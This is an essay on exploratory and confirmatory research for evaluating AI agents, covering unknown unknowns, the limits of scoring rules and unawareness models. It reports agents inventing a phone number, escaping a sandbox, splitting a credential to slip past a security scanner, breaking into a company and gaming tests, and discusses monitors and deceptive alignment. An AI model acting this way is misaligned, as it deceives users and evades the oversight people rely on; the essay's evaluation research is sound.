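# Exploratory and confirmatory research on AI agents: how unforeseen behaviors are found

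## What exploratory and confirmatory research mean for AI agents

Exploratory research is empirical work that produces questions, categories and hypotheses. Confirmatory research tests a claim that researchers fixed in advance, using data other than the data that led them to it. The distinction developed in statistics, where John Tukey championed exploratory data analysis, and later spread to psychology and medicine. It now matters to people who study AI agents too, because agents sometimes do things that nobody had thought to test for. A developer who only checks an agent against a list of known bad behaviors may miss them. Reading the agent's records without a list may reveal more, though each finding is at first only an anecdote.

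Some of the confusion around this comes from the words. "Exploratory" and "unknown unknown" in particular mean different things to different groups of researchers.

### The basic terms, on one example

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, often with memory between sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Software called a scaffold or harness connects the model to its tools. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. A behavior may therefore disappear when someone changes only the harness.

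Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. According to the essay version of the paper, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with its own Mac virtual machine and accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The agent spent 45 minutes writing a breathing-exercise app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and submitting the app. It then checked the status every few minutes for ten days until Apple approved the app. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's review process instead of asking the team for the real one.

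A transcript is the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. The outcome of the App Store run was a live app, so anyone who looked only at the outcome would have called the run a near-complete success. The transcript contained the invented phone number, but the team missed it until a later round of review.

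A targeted evaluation is a test designed to detect or measure a behavior described in advance. For example, a researcher worried that agents invent contact details could prepare fifty forms, each asking for a detail the agent does not have, and count how often it makes one up. Open-ended observation means watching an agent, or reading its transcripts, without a fixed list of behaviors to score. The discovery of the invented phone number was closer to open-ended observation. Kapoor and colleagues had set out to measure whether the app reached the store and how many times a human had to step in, and the invention was one of several extra things they noticed in the logs.

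Their next step was a small example of exploratory research. They suggested that the agent may have used a fictional number because they had told it that it was being evaluated, though they warned that it is hard to say for sure. A confirmatory study would start by turning that guess into a claim (agents invent contact details more often when told they are being evaluated). It would define what counts as an invention, set the number of runs, and then run the agent again with and without the notice. The original transcript could not count towards the result, because the guess came from it. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, which is about biomedicine, calls it a logical fallacy to generate and test a hypothesis on the same data.

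*Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* describes exploratory work as "hypothesis generating and curiosity driven" and confirmatory work as testing specific predictions derived from theories. The definition of confirmatory work needs a little adjusting for agents, because there is not much theory of their behavior to derive predictions from. In practice, the prediction usually comes from someone's earlier reading of agent data, which is fine as long as it is tested on new data.

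*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* notes that researchers often equate "confirmatory" with "planned", but that the two need not go together. A team can plan in detail how it will read two hundred transcripts, including who reads which and for how long, but if it has no hypothesis, the study is still exploratory.

Studies' own labels are not very reliable either. *Position* (2024), a paper on research methods in machine learning, argues that most empirical work in the field is treated as confirmatory when it should be considered exploratory. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* observes that hindsight bias can lead researchers to fit a hypothesis to a result after the fact without meaning to, and that readers then trust the result more than they should. This could happen with the phone number if someone wrote a few months later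 that the App Store run "tested whether agents fabricate information", which it did not.

### Producing the behavior and reading the record

The term "open-ended evaluation" often covers two separate decisions. The first is whether to give the agent a fixed task or put it in an open setting where users, websites and other agents supply the events. The second is whether to apply a fixed score to the record afterwards or read it freely for whatever seems worth noting. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 evaluation papers and keeps these decisions separate. Its scheme has one dimension for where the tasks come from, another for whether they are fixed, adaptive or interactive, and another for how evaluators summarise the behavior, from an average score to manual inspection.

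All four combinations exist. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule. The agent gets a reported problem from a public Python project, and its solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others, so nobody has to look at how the agent did it.

Reading freely through what an agent did can reveal behavior that the score on a fixed task doesn't show. In a flight-booking problem from another benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, by Anthropic's account, came up with a better solution for the customer. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure, and someone had to look at what the agent had done to see why. Anthropic also reports that in some internal tests, again with fixed tasks, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

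Production monitoring is the reverse. The setting is fully open, with real users asking for whatever they want, but the developer tracks metrics and errors it chose beforehand.

*Agents of Chaos* is open-ended in both its setting and its analysis. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, persistent storage and a command line, and invited twenty AI researchers to probe or break them over two weeks. They published eleven main case studies and did not try to estimate failure rates.

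| | Fixed score | Free reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | SWE-bench Verified: do the tests pass? | The flight booking that "failed" and served the customer better |
| Open setting | Metrics and error counts from a live product | Researchers probing agents with email and chat for two weeks |

The setting affects which behaviors occur, while how researchers read the records affects which ones they notice. An agent could do something unprecedented in front of a thousand users while a dashboard of response times and error counts showed nothing unusual. A group that lacks the resources for an open setting can still read the transcripts of benchmarks it has already run, which takes only the readers' time.

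Real studies tend to combine exploratory and confirmatory research. The App Store run had a fixed success criterion and an open-ended reading of the logs. Shapira and colleagues' study was exploratory, but in one case they ran a targeted evaluation by planting a social security number and bank details in a mailbox and checking whether an outsider could get the agent to hand them over.

### Three meanings of "unknown unknown"

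Shapira and colleagues write that their kind of adversarial probing suits the discovery of "unknown unknowns", because a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They are right about counterexamples, but this does not quite show that the method suits finding unknown unknowns. A counterexample contradicts a specific claim, such as the claim that the agent protects its owner's private data, and whoever holds that claim already has a description of the failure. One incident can show that a behavior exists without showing that nobody had described that kind of behavior before, a distinction that the term "unknown unknown" tends to blur.

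A surprising observation may be a new instance of a known failure. Nobody had predicted the made-up phone number at this step of Apple's process, but it fits a failure researchers have known about for years, in which language models make false statements. Shapira and colleagues deliberately excluded weaknesses that the literature already covers, such as hallucination, unless they had consequences specific to agents.

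A familiar failure can also have an unexpected cause. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, an unsurprising result on a hard benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive scaffold, though the published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a similar problem in its own tests. The instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse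 than models that ignored them.

The remaining unknown is a behavior category that nobody had described. A behavior category is a description that groups separate incidents as the same kind of thing. Investigators who lack the description also don't know that their tests leave it out. This sense of "unknown unknown" matters most in the argument for open-ended observation. It is also the hardest to illustrate, because a category stops being unknown once someone describes it.

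Machine-learning researchers had already given the phrase "unknown unknowns" a narrower meaning. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, took it from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about things we don't know we don't know and applied it to classifiers, programs that sort items under labels. One example is a program that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Errors the program makes when it is unsure are known unknowns, and errors it makes when it is confident are unknown unknowns. Unknown unknowns are hard to find by sampling. If fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the program misses 5% of those, fewer than one page in 20,000 is a miss. The researchers therefore paid people to look for pages that would fool the program, with a larger bonus the more confident the program was in its wrong answer. For hate speech,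 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of the pages inspected under the usual procedure, which samples evenly across the program's confidence levels. The program had been fully confident in about a quarter of the errors that people found.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, kept this meaning and automated the search. They imagine a program that has seen only black dogs and only white or brown cats, has learned to go by color, and so labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Their method first groups items that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then spends a limited budget of queries to an "oracle", a source that knows the true label, and shifts towards groups where earlier queries found errors while still trying the others. Each query on an item x earns

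u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x)

where c is the label that the program confidently assigned, o(x) is the oracle's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. The last term subtracts the price of asking, with γ setting how much that price matters.

To use the formula, investigators need an oracle that can choose the right label from an existing list, as when it labels a white dog "dog". For an agent's transcript there may be no such list, and without the right label nobody can compute the bracket. Lakkaraju and colleagues also assume that the errors cluster and that the recorded features can tell the clusters apart, and they say that without usable features no algorithm would beat blind search. In their setting, the unknowns are errors the program makes with confidence, whereas with agents they are what the people who write the tests don't know. Google Research's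 *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* still uses the classifier definition of the term, which is cases where a model is confident and wrong.

I would not want to make the gap between the two usages wider than it is.

Attenberg and colleagues also ask whether the program's builders overlooked a particular kind of hate speech, and they cite hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real cases. They then trained a new model on the errors people had found, to see whether the errors had anything in common, and concluded that they formed coherent areas rather than isolated oddities. A cluster of confident errors can thus lead someone to a missing description, although a person still has to look at the cluster and name it.

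### How finely to draw a category

Every claim that an agent has done something new depends on how finely behaviors are categorized. For example, hatred of data miners was not a new category under the label "hate speech", but it probably was on a finer list that named the targets.

Whether an agent's behavior counts as new depends on how it is described. In one incident in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disabled its own email client to keep a secret. Described that way, the behavior is new, or at least it is hard to imagine that anyone had a test for it. But it is also an example of disproportionate action, which is a familiar problem. Shapira and colleagues title the case "Disproportionate Response" and compare it to the frame problem, a decades-old puzzle in AI about how a system can work out what its actions will change and what they will leave alone.

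Whether a behavior counts as new depends on how finely behaviors are categorized. If the categories are as coarse as "the agent did something its owner did not want", no observation can be new, and if they are fine enough, every transcript is. Counts of new behaviors also depend on the categories. The abstract of *Agents of Chaos* lists identity spoofing, disclosure of sensitive information, uncontrolled resource use and several more as separate behaviors, while its introduction groups much of the same material under "failures of social coherence". Another team could have divided the failures from the same two weeks into five kinds or thirty, so counts from studies that use different categories can't be fairly compared.

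There is probably no correct level of detail for a category, but some levels are more useful than others. The category "disproportionate action" gives a test designer very little idea of what to set up. "Destroys a shared resource when it lacks the tool for a smaller deletion" is specific enough that she could remove a tool and see what happens, and it also covers cases that don't involve email. A reasonable working rule is to count a category as new if it would change what someone tests or repairs, and if no item on a list written before the reading would have led a grader to flag the incident. The list matters more than the exact rule, because without one it is easy in hindsight to claim either that the old category already covered the case or that the case is a discovery.

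### Open-world evaluations and the "exploratory" paradigm

Two terms in the recent literature sit close to open-ended observation and are easily taken for it. One is the open-world evaluation, a long task in a real or realistic setting that evaluators run only a few times and judge mainly by reading transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues give five criteria:

1. Openness: the agent works in a deployment setting with live users, services or platforms, and not in a sandbox.
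2. Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. Number of tasks: there is one task, or a small set that people can inspect closely.
4. Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
5. Method of evaluation: the verdict rests mainly on close analysis of the logs, and not on one aggregate number.

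No single criterion decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude Plays Pokemon, in which a model played a video game on a public livestream, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it meets most of the other criteria. They describe a scale that starts with single questions and answers, moves through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and agent benchmarks with log analysis, and ends with open-world evaluations.

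Open-world evaluations mainly aim to measure capability, particularly its upper bound, which is what an agent can do when someone removes incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it. This is sound for measuring capability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it knew about the test. They accept that such awareness is a much bigger worry when the question is how a model is disposed to act. If being told about the evaluation prompted the agent to invent the phone number, the incident is weak evidence about agents that haven't been told. Open-world evaluations do produce unplanned observations, and their logs are good material for open-ended reading, but these observations are a by-product of studies designed to measure capability.

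The other term is "exploratory" itself. Burden and colleagues divide AI evaluation into six paradigms, by which they mean groups of studies that share goals, methods and assumptions:

| Paradigm | What it does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compares systems on standard sets of tasks | 72 |
| Evals | Looks for unsafe behavior, often by adversarial probing | 13 |
| Construct-Oriented | Infers underlying abilities from test results | 15 |
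| Exploratory | Tests a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 |
| Real-World Impact | Measures the effect of a system on people's work | 4 |
| Test, Evaluation, Verification and Validation | Seeks guarantees of reliable operation | 10 |

A few papers fall under more than one of the six paradigms that Burden and colleagues describe. Research in their Exploratory paradigm "begins by forming a hypothesis", after which researchers design tasks that isolate the effect and rule out other explanations. Their model case is a study of the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". In older statistical terms, much of this work is confirmatory or close to it, because the hypothesis comes before the tests. Reading transcripts with no hypothesis does not fit easily into any of the six paradigms, although adversarial probing, which falls under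 Evals, comes near. Burden and colleagues do say that hypotheses in the Exploratory paradigm often come from anecdotal observation of the system.

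## The argument that a test can find only the behaviors someone thought to name

People who favor open-ended observation of AI agents usually start by objecting that tests can find only what evaluators anticipate. *Limitations*, the closing section of a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the standard argument that evaluators may therefore miss whole categories of capability or risk that nobody has conceived of yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

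One version of this argument is true, but others are false. The versions are easy to confuse, so it helps to write the argument out in steps.

1. A targeted evaluation reports only what its scoring rule computes from the transcripts.
2. A scoring rule responds only to behaviors that its author described beforehand.
3. An unknown unknown is a kind of behavior that the investigators have not described.
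4. So the scores come out the same whether or not the agent has an unknown unknown.
5. So no targeted evaluation reveals an unknown unknown, however many times the investigators run it.

To support open-ended observation, the argument also needs the premise that a person reading without a list of behaviors can notice a kind that nobody has described. The five steps don't support that claim about readers.

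### Why more runs do not help

The textbook lists two other limits of testing that people often confuse with this one. Evaluators can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations an agent might meet, because the number of combinations of models, tools and permissions grows so quickly. They may also fail to bring out an ability the model has. For example, GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built the right scaffolding around it. More runs in more situations improve coverage, and better scaffolding helps reveal hidden abilities, but neither helps if the scoring rule doesn't include the behavior.

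The argument can be made exact. Write t for a transcript and s(t) for the score that the rule assigns to it, which could be a single number or a row of twenty yes-or-no answers. Suppose agents A and B differ only in a behavior on which s does not depend. Then every possible score v is equally likely for both:

P_A(s(t) = v) = P_B(s(t) = v)

If the runs are independent, the probability of a series of scores is the product of the probabilities of the individual scores. Any series is therefore also equally probable for both agents, however many runs there are. Someone who has only the scores can do no better than chance at identifying which agent produced them.

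Suppose a test scores two agents, A and B, on a list of twenty behaviors, such as inventing contact details or deleting files without asking. Both agents show each behavior in 1% of runs. In 30% of its runs, agent B also leaves instructions for other agents in shared files, which nobody put on the list. After 10,000 runs of each agent, the evaluators have seen each listed behavior about 100 times per agent and know its rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Agent B has also left about 3,000 sets of instructions, but the two agents' scores differ only by chance.

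A scored behavior that is extremely rare makes a useful comparison. The table gives the chance that the scores contain at least one instance.

| Runs | Scored behavior, once in 10,000 runs | Unscored behavior, 3 in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0 |

Suppose someone reads ten of agent B's transcripts. There is a 97% chance that at least one contains the instructions. Even if she notices them only one time in five when they appear, she has a 46% chance of finding them after ten transcripts and a 95% chance after fifty. Reading works this well here because the behavior is common in this example. If agent B did it once in 10,000 runs, fifty transcripts would almost certainly contain no instance.

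The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agents differ *only* in the unscored behavior. Real behaviors tend to affect other measures too. An agent that stops to write notes to other agents takes longer, and perhaps finishes fewer tasks, so a test that records time would give the two agents different scores. The evaluator would learn that agent B is slow, but she would have to read the transcripts to find out what else it was doing.

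### Models of people who are unaware of something

Economists had a similar problem modeling people who fail to foresee something. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his driveway. The economist Oliver Hart had failed to foresee this about his own house. The man does not know that the regulations forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

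The standard model starts with a set Ω of states, each of which is one way the world might be. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which the driveway is illegal. A person knows E if E holds in every state he considers possible. K(E) stands for the states in which he knows E, and U(E) for the states in which he is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues ask three things of unawareness:

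- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that he does not know it.
- KU introspection: nobody knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They add necessitation, the usual assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. It then takes one line to show that nobody is ever unaware of anything. With ¬ for "the states not in",

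U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step follows from AU introspection, and the second follows from plausibility applied to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement is all of Ω. By necessitation, the person knows Ω in every state, so there is no state in which he could be unaware of E.

Their main example shows how a model can seem to avoid this. On a quiet night the dog has not barked, as it would have at a human intruder, and the cat has not howled, as it would have at a strange dog. Sherlock Holmes concludes that neither came. Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three cases possible: a human intruder, a strange dog, or neither. In the model, he doesn't know there was a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks just like unawareness. But if the modeler defines unawareness as having no knowledge of the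 event at any level, Watson is aware in the same model that he is unaware of this very event, which makes no sense.

A designer who works from a list of twenty behaviors is in a similar position. If she is unsure which of them an agent has, she can assign a probability to each, but none of those probabilities represents a twenty-first behavior. Dekel and colleagues give the intuition that a person unaware of some possibility must not fully understand the state space, but the usual models assume that she does. The comparison with the designer is an analogy, since their theorem is about knowledge, not tests.

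The theorem has also drawn several replies. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects necessitation, arguing that someone who is really unaware violates it, and proposes a weaker version that allows unawareness. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, keep the demands on unawareness and change the model. They replace the single state space with several, some with richer vocabularies than others, so that a person can reason inside a poorer space without seeing what it lacks. This seems the closest to the testing case, where a later team with a longer list can describe what the earlier team's list left out.

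Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, find a gap in the original argument. Dekel and colleagues assume that their three axioms hold in every state, including states included only to describe what the person considers possible, but their reasons for the axioms apply only to states that represent real situations. Fritz and Lederman build a standard three-state model in which the axioms hold at the real state and the person there is unaware of something.

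Fritz and Lederman then prove a new impossibility result that needs only the real states. It shows that a person who is aware of one event is aware of every event, assuming that someone who is aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q, and that someone who is aware of "not p" is aware of p. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and a trivial truth", so a person who is aware of E is aware of the trivial truth. The trivial truth is the negation of the contradiction, so she is aware of the contradiction too. The contradiction is the same set as "the contradiction and F" for any event F, so she is also aware of F. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by arguing that some kinds of awareness don't follow the rule about "p and q".

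Those kinds of awareness matter more for testing than the theorems do. "Aware" can mean attending to a thing, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. Inspector Gregory, in the original Holmes story, had the concepts he needed to think about a silent dog but wasn't attending to it. Tests probably miss many behaviors for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues knew that language models make things up, but they were not checking for it on Apple's form. A team can easily fix inattention by borrowing another team's list or asking a colleague what it forgot, but if nobody has the concept, discussing the list for longer is unlikely to supply it.

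### A hypothesis with no definite likelihood

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony wrote about the same gap in Bayesian reasoning, in which people update the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in. The probabilities have to add up to one, so an honest reasoner reserves some for "none of the above", which Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. But updating with Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and nobody can work that out for a hypothesis that makes no definite claim.

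Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a 50% chance of having no harmful behavior, a 30% chance of having at least one of the twenty on her list, and a 20% chance of having only harmful behaviors that are not on the list. The agent then passes every test. A harmless agent would certainly pass, and she reckons that an agent with a listed behavior would pass 1% of the time. How often would an agent with an unlisted behavior pass? If the scores don't depend on that behavior at all, it always passes, and

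P(unlisted | pass) = 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2) = 28%

So the clean result has made an unlisted behavior more likely than before, because it has nearly ruled out the listed ones and their probability is redistributed among the remaining possibilities. If unlisted behaviors tend to occur alongside listed ones, so that an agent with an unlisted behavior would pass only 10% of the time, the probability of an unlisted behavior falls to about 4%. Whether the agent is 71% or 96% likely to be harmless depends on that pass rate, which the evaluator has no basis for estimating.

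Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, replied that scientists can compare the hypotheses they do have. The catch-all cancels out in the ratio of two probabilities, so the evaluator can say that a listed behavior is now about 170 times less likely than a harmless agent, whichever figure she picks for the unlisted behaviors. That ratio is enough to choose between two explanations of the same result, but to decide whether to release the agent she needs the probability that it is harmless. She can also shrink the catch-all by describing a behavior in it. Once somebody writes down "leaves instructions for other agents", that behavior takes a share of the 20% and gets its own likelihood, and she can test for it.

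### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues from the historical record that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives to their theories. Scientists in the past often settled on a theory by eliminating its rivals, but had not thought of the theory their successors came to accept, which the evidence of the time supported just as well. Elimination works only if the list of possibilities is complete, and concluding that an agent is fine because tests for twenty bad behaviors found none is an argument by elimination.

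Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more people, methods and data than it had in the nineteenth century, so past failures are weak evidence about the present. This reply doesn't help much with agents, because the agents keep changing. A list of behaviors that was complete for models that gave up at an obstacle may not be complete for models that keep trying for an hour. OpenAI reports this kind of change between its earlier models and its long-running model.

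A better reply is that elimination is sound wherever someone can show that the options cover every case. For example, an agent either wrote to a file outside its assigned folder or did not, and nobody needs to have imagined which file, or why. This explains much of what is wrong with the five-step argument.

### Objections to the premises

#### The run may contain what the score leaves out

A targeted test can provoke a behavior that nobody named, and someone reading the transcript can notice it. OpenAI reports that one of its models, while taking a public benchmark on training a small language model quickly, found a way around the restrictions on its sandbox and posted its result on a public site. OpenAI does not say how its staff noticed. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test, in their case of hacking ability.

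So a targeted test can reveal behaviors that no one named in advance, although its scores measure only the named ones. Anyone who keeps only the scores discards the evidence that could have revealed the others.

How much a test can uncover depends on how freely it lets the agent act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. One item from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark describes a woman pointing a gun and offers three numbered replies. In an item from another benchmark, TrustLLM, a babysitter can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe. A model that follows the format can choose only from behaviors the test's author wrote down, so the transcript contains little more information than the score.

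Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also doubt that such answers measure even the behaviors they name. They invent a questionnaire item in which a model is told it will be replaced tomorrow and asked whether it will copy itself. Then they write out what an agent in that position might receive: colleagues' messages arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's benchmark score, and a cheerful email that mentions an upgrade. The agent would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and it would not be given a yes-or-no question. To infer the agent's conduct from the questionnaire, an evaluator has to assume that the answers predict what a model does inside a scaffold, and that behavior in one real situation predicts behavior in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence against the first assumption is preliminary.

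#### Broad instructions

An evaluator could tell a grader, human or automated, to flag anything concerning. That instruction names almost no specific behaviors, but it still produces a score, because the grader either flags each transcript or doesn't. This is a counterexample to the premise that scoring rules respond only to behaviors their authors described.

One could defend the premise by saying that a test with such an instruction is not a targeted evaluation. That definition is fair, because the grader is then doing open-ended observation and reporting the result as a yes or a no. But the distinction is then between kinds of scoring, and a team can switch from one to the other by changing a sentence in the grader's instructions.

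Even with a broad instruction, the grader flags only what it finds concerning, so behavior that looks harmless or merely odd to it will get through. In the toy case, a grader might well regard notes to other agents as good teamwork. An automated grader also makes the same judgment every time. If it finds the notes unobjectionable in one transcript, it will probably find them unobjectionable in all 3,000, whereas five human readers might disagree. Flagging a transcript also doesn't describe the behavior in it, so a count of a hundred flagged transcripts doesn't show whether they are a hundred instances of one new category or of none.

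#### Situations that nobody imagined

Software can generate huge numbers of test situations, including ones that no designer would have written, and automated auditors already do this. Such a search is a good answer to the concern about coverage in the textbook. If the agent misbehaves only when a planning tool, a shared calendar and an expired password are all present, the search has some chance of finding that combination.

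The search changes which transcripts exist but not how they are scored. If the scoring rule doesn't cover notes to other agents, a million strange situations will produce many such notes, but none will be recorded in the scores. A search that learns from its results has the same problem, because it moves towards situations with high scores, which contain more of what the rule already measures.

A designer can partly avoid this limit by rewarding novelty. The search then favors transcripts that are unlike earlier ones, so she has to define "unlike" but doesn't have to say what she expects to find. If the comparison uses run length, tools called and words written, two transcripts that differ only in other ways count as alike. Her choice of features therefore still limits what the search can find, but the limit may be much less restrictive, since a few dozen general features can pick out far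 more than twenty named behaviors can.

#### General properties

The strongest objection is that people can describe a behavior in general terms and so catch instances they never imagined. "The agent acted outside its authorized scope" covers sending email from the wrong account, but it also covers unauthorized actions that no one has thought of yet. In the five-step argument, "described" wrongly implies that each kind of behavior needs its own entry on the list.

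After its incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run as it unfolds, checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and can pause the session. Reviewing the whole run is necessary because each step may look acceptable on its own. In one case, the agent had split up a credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved before, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but does not quite test the general-property idea, because OpenAI gives no rates and the replays came from incidents that its staff already knew about and had used to design the safeguards. In one of the missed cases, the agent tried to log in to other employees'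 machines without a good reason. A rule about boundaries seems to cover exactly this behavior, so the monitor had the description it needed but did not apply it.

A general property also doesn't cover problems that arise when an agent does something it was permitted to do. The agent that submitted the iPhone app had permission to fill in Apple's form, and it entered an invented phone number. The agent in Shapira and colleagues' study that disabled its own email client had been given control of the client. A rule about authorized scope would not obviously catch either. A wider rule is always possible, such as "did anything its owner would object to", but deciding whether it applies takes as much judgment as "flag anything concerning" did. Narrow descriptions are easy to apply but leave a lot out, and as they get wider, the result depends more on who is applying them.

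Somebody also has to think of the general property. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs after it had watched the model misbehave. The idea that an agent should stay within its limits is very old, but OpenAI learned from the incidents that checking actions one by one would not enforce those limits.

### Named threats or unknown ones

Even if tests do miss some behaviors, looking for those behaviors isn't necessarily a good use of time. AI safety researchers argued about this in 2022, under a forum post by Marius Hobbhahn first titled *AGI safety researchers should focus (only/mostly) on deceptive alignment*. An AI system is deceptively aligned if it seems to share its developers' aims and passes every relevant check, but in fact pursues something else. Hobbhahn argued that deceptive alignment makes nearly every bad scenario worse. He also thought that companies would neglect it, because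 they have commercial reasons to fix the failures their customers notice and few reasons to look for hidden ones.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that this advice was "actively harmful". His most confident prediction about advanced AI was that there would be surprises, and he argued that people who plan for a single scenario end up with solutions that fail in the others. He saw two ways to prepare for them. One is to understand a component so thoroughly that every assumption is written down, as in a mathematical proof, though he thought this approach would cover only a small part of the problem. The other is to plan for a wide variety of scenarios.

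Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive alignment Hobbhahn had drawn on, made the case for named threats in a reply. He agreed that unknown unknowns are in some sense the biggest problem in AI safety, and had recently opened a post with the same thought. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) set out eight levels of tools for seeing what goes on inside a model. But he thought it extremely hard to do good work on unknown unknowns directly. He argued that researchers need a concrete failure to work on, even when they are building general tools for looking inside models, and that it makes sense to begin with the most worrying one they know of. He expected his specific guesses about deceptive alignment to be wrong, but he put about 60% on people looking back at a disaster and concluding that deceptive alignment, broadly defined, had been part of it. His best guess was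 that the unknown unknowns would be variations on the problems that already look worst.

Wentworth accepted the point about concreteness but said it didn't go far enough. As a software engineer, he had advised people building a library, which is code for others to reuse, to keep in mind at least three uses that were as different as possible. He wanted researchers to do the same. Hobbhahn later changed the title to *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* and wrote that his original message had been too strong.

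The two sides are closer than "actively harmful" suggests, since both want concrete cases and differ over how many and how varied they should be. Neither was discussing reading agent transcripts, where the argument looks different. In 2022 it was hard to say what working directly on unknown unknowns would involve. A team with ten thousand transcripts can now start by reading them, although this may prove slow or fruitless.

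Open exploration also gives researchers concrete failures to test for, which is a better defense of it than predicting that there will be surprises. Someone worried about agents that trick people over the internet will think of forged emails and fake websites. She is less likely to think of an agent that identifies the person behind an anonymous account from their writing style until someone has seen a model do something similar. After that, she can build a test for it.

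OpenAI's experience supports both sides. The company saw failures in use that its existing evaluations had missed, turned them into new evaluations, and found that improving the model on those led to safer behavior after deployment. The improvement came from working on concrete cases, as Hubinger recommended, and the cases came from watching the model. The cases also fit his guess about variations on known problems, since an agent that slips out of its sandbox to finish a task is a new example of a fairly old worry. One company's account of one model can't show how often surprises are such variations. If nearly all of them are, tests for general properties will catch most of them and open-ended reading will add little, but if a fair number are not, evaluators who test only for listed behaviors will keep learning about other failures from their users.

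Deceptive alignment is an awkward example for both sides. It has had a name for years, yet by definition the system passes the checks. An agent that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it produces clean scores and clean transcripts. Reading those transcripts without a list of behaviors to look for would not help, because the behavior has to appear somewhere in the record before anyone can find it there.

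### The argument that survives

After these objections, the argument needs more careful premises:

1. Someone who has only the scores cannot detect a difference between agents that leaves the probabilities of the scores unchanged, however many runs there are.
2. A scoring rule built from a list of descriptions, specific or general, leaves the scores unchanged for any behavior that fits none of the descriptions as the grader applies them and has no effect on how often the others occur.
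3. Investigators cannot in general show that their list leaves no such harmful behavior out.
4. So clean scores are evidence about the listed behaviors and whatever tends to accompany them, and they give no assurance about the rest.

The first premise is a mathematical certainty, and the second follows from what it means for a score to depend on a list. A critic should attack the third. It fails in narrow settings, such as when an agent can only read one file and return a number, and designers can make it fail more often by giving agents less freedom. For an agent with email, a command line and several weeks, nobody has come close to a complete list.

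This version of the argument gives evaluators a reason to keep the transcripts and have a person or a program read a sample of them, with instructions that aren't limited to the behaviors on the list. In the toy case, the sample was fifty of the 10,000 transcripts. This version is compatible with targeted tests being informative and with their runs containing surprises.

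## Whether observation can reveal a category nobody had in mind

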